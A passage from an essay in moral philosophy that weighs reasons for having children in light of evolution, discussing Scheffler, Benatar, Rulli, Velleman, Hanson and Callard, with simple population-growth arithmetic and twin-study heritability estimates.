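People don't seem to care about the survival of their own genes in the same way they care about the survival of humanity. Suppose a cancer researcher learns that neither she nor any of her relatives will have children, but that humanity will flourish for thousands of years. She may be sad about her family, but she has no reason to think her research is pointless, because the patients it will help don't need to be related to her.

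In a comment printed with Scheffler's lectures, Frankfurt replied that many things would keep their value, including music and the relief of pain. In another comment, Susan Wolf suggested that people might recover from the shock and find a purpose in looking after one another. Scheffler's conjecture is a psychological prediction that nobody can test properly. But his argument needs only part of it to be true, and it is hard to believe that people would carry on just as before.

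The philosopher Mark Johnston raised a deeper worry when he asked whether life on this view resembles a Ponzi scheme, in which each investor's profit comes from the next investor's money. If every generation's activities get their value from the generation after, the last generation's activities have none, so neither do those of the generation before it, and so on back to the first. This objection succeeds only if all the value comes from later people. A composer may value her music partly for itself and partly because she expects others to hear it, and she can reasonably expect people to hear it for a long time without expecting them to hear it forever.

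Even if Scheffler is right, the reason to want later generations isn't a reason for any particular couple to have a child. Suppose the world's population reached nine billion and fertility then stayed at the American rate of 1.57 children per woman, below the 2.1 needed to replace each generation. Each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the last, and the population would take some 32 generations, or 800 years, to fall below a million. A couple today can reasonably leave the survival of humanity to others. If everyone reasoned that way for long enough, there would be a problem, but governments could respond by making it easier for people to have the children they already want.

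### Whether optimism hides the harm

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, thinks the end of humanity would be no loss. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm. One of his arguments bears directly on evolved values:

1. People tend to remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, get used to hardship, and judge their lives by comparison with others who suffer the same hardships.
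2. Selection would have favoured this optimism, because people who thought life was terrible would have been less likely to have children.
3. So the fact that most people are glad to be alive is poor evidence that their lives are good.
4. When we look closely, lives contain a great deal of hunger, tiredness, pain, frustration and grief.
5. So prospective parents should not rely on their own cheerful impression of what a life is like.

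The third step is reasonable as a warning. A couple who know that people forget pain should give some weight to how pain feels at the time. But the argument shows only that people overrate their lives, and a life can be good without being as good as the person living it thinks. Selection also biased some feelings in the other direction. An animal that ran from ten harmless noises lost less than one that ignored a single lion, so people may worry far more than their circumstances justify.

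People who get used to hardship aren't always misjudging it, either. If a man who loses a leg comes to enjoy his days as much as before, part of what made the loss bad has gone. Benatar can answer that a contented person may still be badly off by an objective standard, such as one based on how much that person can do or know. But Benatar then needs to defend that standard and explain why it should be so demanding that no human life meets it.

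Kahane's objection to Singer applies here too. If having evolved through natural selection discredits people's gladness, it also discredits their hatred of pain, and Benatar has no case that life is bad without relying on that hatred.

Benatar's other main argument doesn't rely on evolution. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists to miss it. Someone who never exists therefore avoids all pain and loses nothing. Critics ask why the absence of pleasure can't also be bad when nobody exists to miss it. Benatar replies that his view explains why people think it wrong to create a miserable child but not wrong to refrain from creating a happy one. But people might also think this because they have stronger duties not to harm than to benefit. Benatar's view also implies that a blissful life with one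 pinprick would be worse than never existing, which he accepts but most people find incredible.

His discussion does show that a parent's wish for a child, however sincerely endorsed, isn't the only consideration, because the child will have to live the life. A couple who know that their child's life would probably be short and agonising have a strong reason not to conceive, though optimism may keep them from seeing it.

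### Whether the child should be genetically one's own

Many people who want to raise a child want one who is genetically related to them. In "Preferring a Genetically-Related Child" (2016), Tina Rulli asks whether this preference could outweigh a duty to adopt. She assumes, for the sake of argument, that people who want to be parents have some duty to adopt a child who needs a family instead of creating one who doesn't yet need anything.

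Rulli considers eight reasons people may prefer a genetic child to an adopted one. They may want a child who looks like them, who resembles the wider family, or who has a similar mind. They may think they will love a genetic child more easily, or hope for a kind of immortality. They may value the genetic link itself, want to be someone who has created a person, or want to experience pregnancy. She concludes that none of these reasons defeats a duty to adopt, except possibly the wish to experience pregnancy.

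Several of the reasons for wanting a genetically related child look weak once people understand what genes do. A musical couple may hope for a musical child, but the child could take after a tone-deaf grandfather. Adoptive parents often love their children as much as other parents do. If someone wants the genetic link for its own sake, it is hard to see why that wish should count for more than a child's need for a home.

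J. David Velleman argues in "Family History" (2005) that people come to understand themselves partly by knowing the relatives they resemble. If he is right, a genetic family can benefit the child as well as the parent. Many adopted people search for their biological relatives, but others show little interest, and adoptive families can often help with the search. Velleman's argument is also a stronger reason to tell children about their origins than to create new children when others are waiting to be adopted.

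A more practical reply is that adoption can be slow and expensive, agencies turn many applicants away, and in some countries far more couples want to adopt a healthy baby than there are babies to adopt. A couple who can't adopt have no duty to. Rulli's argument applies to people who could adopt and prefer not to, and it doesn't challenge their wish to be parents. So far as their preference for a biological child is a desire to spread their genes, reflection weakens it. A woman who wants to carry a child herself has a reason that knowledge of evolution doesn't weaken, though she may still have to weigh it against the needs of existing children.

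### Hanson's prediction

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that people today have a mess of desires instead of a single concern for descendants, but he doesn't think this will last. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Selection favours creatures that do whatever leaves more descendants in the long run.
2. In stable surroundings, a bundle of separate desires can achieve this.
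3. In varied and changing surroundings, a creature that knows what it is aiming at can work out better ways to get there.
4. So, with enough further selection, our descendants will know that they value having descendants, and will value it directly.

Hanson calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He thinks it applies to artificial descendants as well as biological ones, and under any form of society. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour people who were good at winning its approval. The only way out he sees is to stop evolution or nearly stop it. That would take a government with power over all of civilisation, and he fears that such a civilisation would slowly rot. He later added that some other set of values might happen to maximise reproduction too, though he doubts that people could maintain the conditions this requires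 for long.

People who don't care about any of this are free to pursue the values they have now, but Hanson says they must accept that tendencies like theirs will become "a declining fraction of future behavior".

The prediction has a weak point at the fourth step. Selection works on what is already there. Because of contraception, sexual desire now leads to fewer births, so the wish for a baby matters more. Selection could make that wish stronger and more common, which would be a much smaller change than giving people an abstract concern for their descendants. Religions that encourage large families can also grow without any of their members caring about fitness. Hanson may be right that an abstract goal would work better in the end, but *Thou Art Godshatter* described how selection did not produce that goal before, and it might not this time either.

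### A growing group, in numbers

The size of the effect depends on how reliably children take after their parents. Suppose 1 per cent of a population wants large families, and that this group multiplies 20 per cent faster per generation than everyone else. If their children always keep the trait, and nobody else acquires it, the ratio of the group to the rest is multiplied by 1.2 each generation. It starts at 1 to 99, so after *n* generations it is

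1.2ⁿ / 99

The group passes half the population when 1.2ⁿ exceeds 99, where n is the number of generations. This first happens after 26 generations, when 1.2ⁿ is about 114 and the group makes up about 54 per cent of the population. If a generation lasts 25 years, that takes 650 years.

Now suppose that only a fraction *t* of the group's children keep the trait and the others join the rest of the population. If the group's share is *p*, its share in the next generation is

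p′ = 1.2 × t × p / (1 + 0.2 × p)

The group can grow from a small start only if 1.2 × *t* is more than 1, so it must keep more than 83 per cent of its children. Even then it doesn't take over, because its share stops rising when its losses equal its extra births, at a share of (1.2 × *t* − 1) / 0.2.

| Children who keep the trait | Share after 26 generations | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
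| 100% | 54% | 100% |
| 95% | 21% | 70% |
| 90% | 6% | 40% |
| 80% | 0.3% | 0% |

A group that keeps 95 per cent of its children as members takes 40 generations to pass half of the population, and one that keeps 90 per cent never does. A bigger advantage in births would make up for bigger losses. If the group had twice as many children as other people, it would need to keep only a little over half of them to grow.

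In the real world, family size passes from parents to children only weakly. People with many siblings tend to have somewhat more children than average, but in developed countries the correlation is usually no more than about 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of this is genetic. To estimate how much, researchers compare identical twins, who share almost all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. Heritability, the part of the variation between people that genetic differences account for, is then roughly

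2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

If the correlations were 0.35 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins, heritability would be 0.2. The method assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect how many children they have, and that assumption is open to doubt. In a 1999 study of Danish twins, Hans-Peter Kohler and colleagues found a genetic influence on whether people consciously tried to have a child. Rotkirch thinks this influence grows as women gain more choice. In 2015, Felix Tropf and colleagues used DNA instead of twins and estimated that common genetic variants accounted for about 10 per cent of the variation in how many children British and Dutch women had.

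So selection has some variation to act on, but the average family is far less faithful than the group in the first row of the table. Some communities, such as the Old Order Amish in North America, come closer. Amish families are very large, well over three-quarters of their children join the church as adults, and their population has grown quickly for a century. No one knows whether that growth will continue for another 26 generations, since both birth rates and the share of children who stay can change within a lifetime.

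### Spreading values without children

In *Purposes*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard told Hanson she doubted that evolution gives anyone a purpose. She argued that round stones may gather at the bottom of a hill, but the hill didn't want them there, and a stone that became conscious would be wrong to conclude that reaching the bottom had been its goal. Hanson replied that people, unlike hills, have goals, and that we can use evolution to predict what those goals will be. Both points are correct. Callard's rules out any argument from "selection produced you" to "your purpose is to reproduce", but Hanson's prediction doesn't need that argument.

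Callard also pointed out that people can pass on what they care about without having children. She was writing a book on Socrates and hoped to spread a habit of philosophical argument. Hanson answered with the example of a town devoted to getting people to wear pink and purple. The town might succeed everywhere and still disappear, and whatever had made its people promote those colours would disappear with it. He said that habits spread in packages, and that a package without enough fertility will "go away" in the long run.

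Both are partly right, as a change to the example shows. Suppose a group has 20 per cent *fewer* children than other people and keeps all of them, but also persuades 5 per cent of everyone else's children to join in each generation. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, it grows to a quarter and stays there, because converts then make up for its low fertility. So Callard is right that a way of life can last without high fertility, as celibate monks have shown for many centuries. But the group relies on other people to have the children it recruits, and if those children became harder to persuade, it would shrink.

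### What follows for someone deciding now

Even if Hanson is right that nearly everyone in the distant future will care above all about having descendants, that gives nobody today a reason to want descendants. Thinking otherwise would repeat Spencer's mistake. If selection were about to favour cruelty, a kind person would have a reason to resist the change and no reason to become cruel ahead of time.

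The prediction does matter to people who want their values to last. A woman who loves music and hopes people will still play Bach in a thousand years has an instrumental reason to care who will be there to play him. She could have children and teach them the piano, but teaching other people's children, giving money to a music school or writing a book might do more, since her own children may not care for music. What she has reason to do depends on which of these would work. Someone who hopes only for a good life for himself and his friends doesn't have even this reason.

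She should also limit how much weight she gives to reproduction. Suppose she decided that music would survive only among people who put reproduction first, and raised her children to do so. They would play Bach as long as it helped them attract partners or hold the family together, and would drop him once it didn't. She would have descendants, but they wouldn't carry on the love of music that made her want them.
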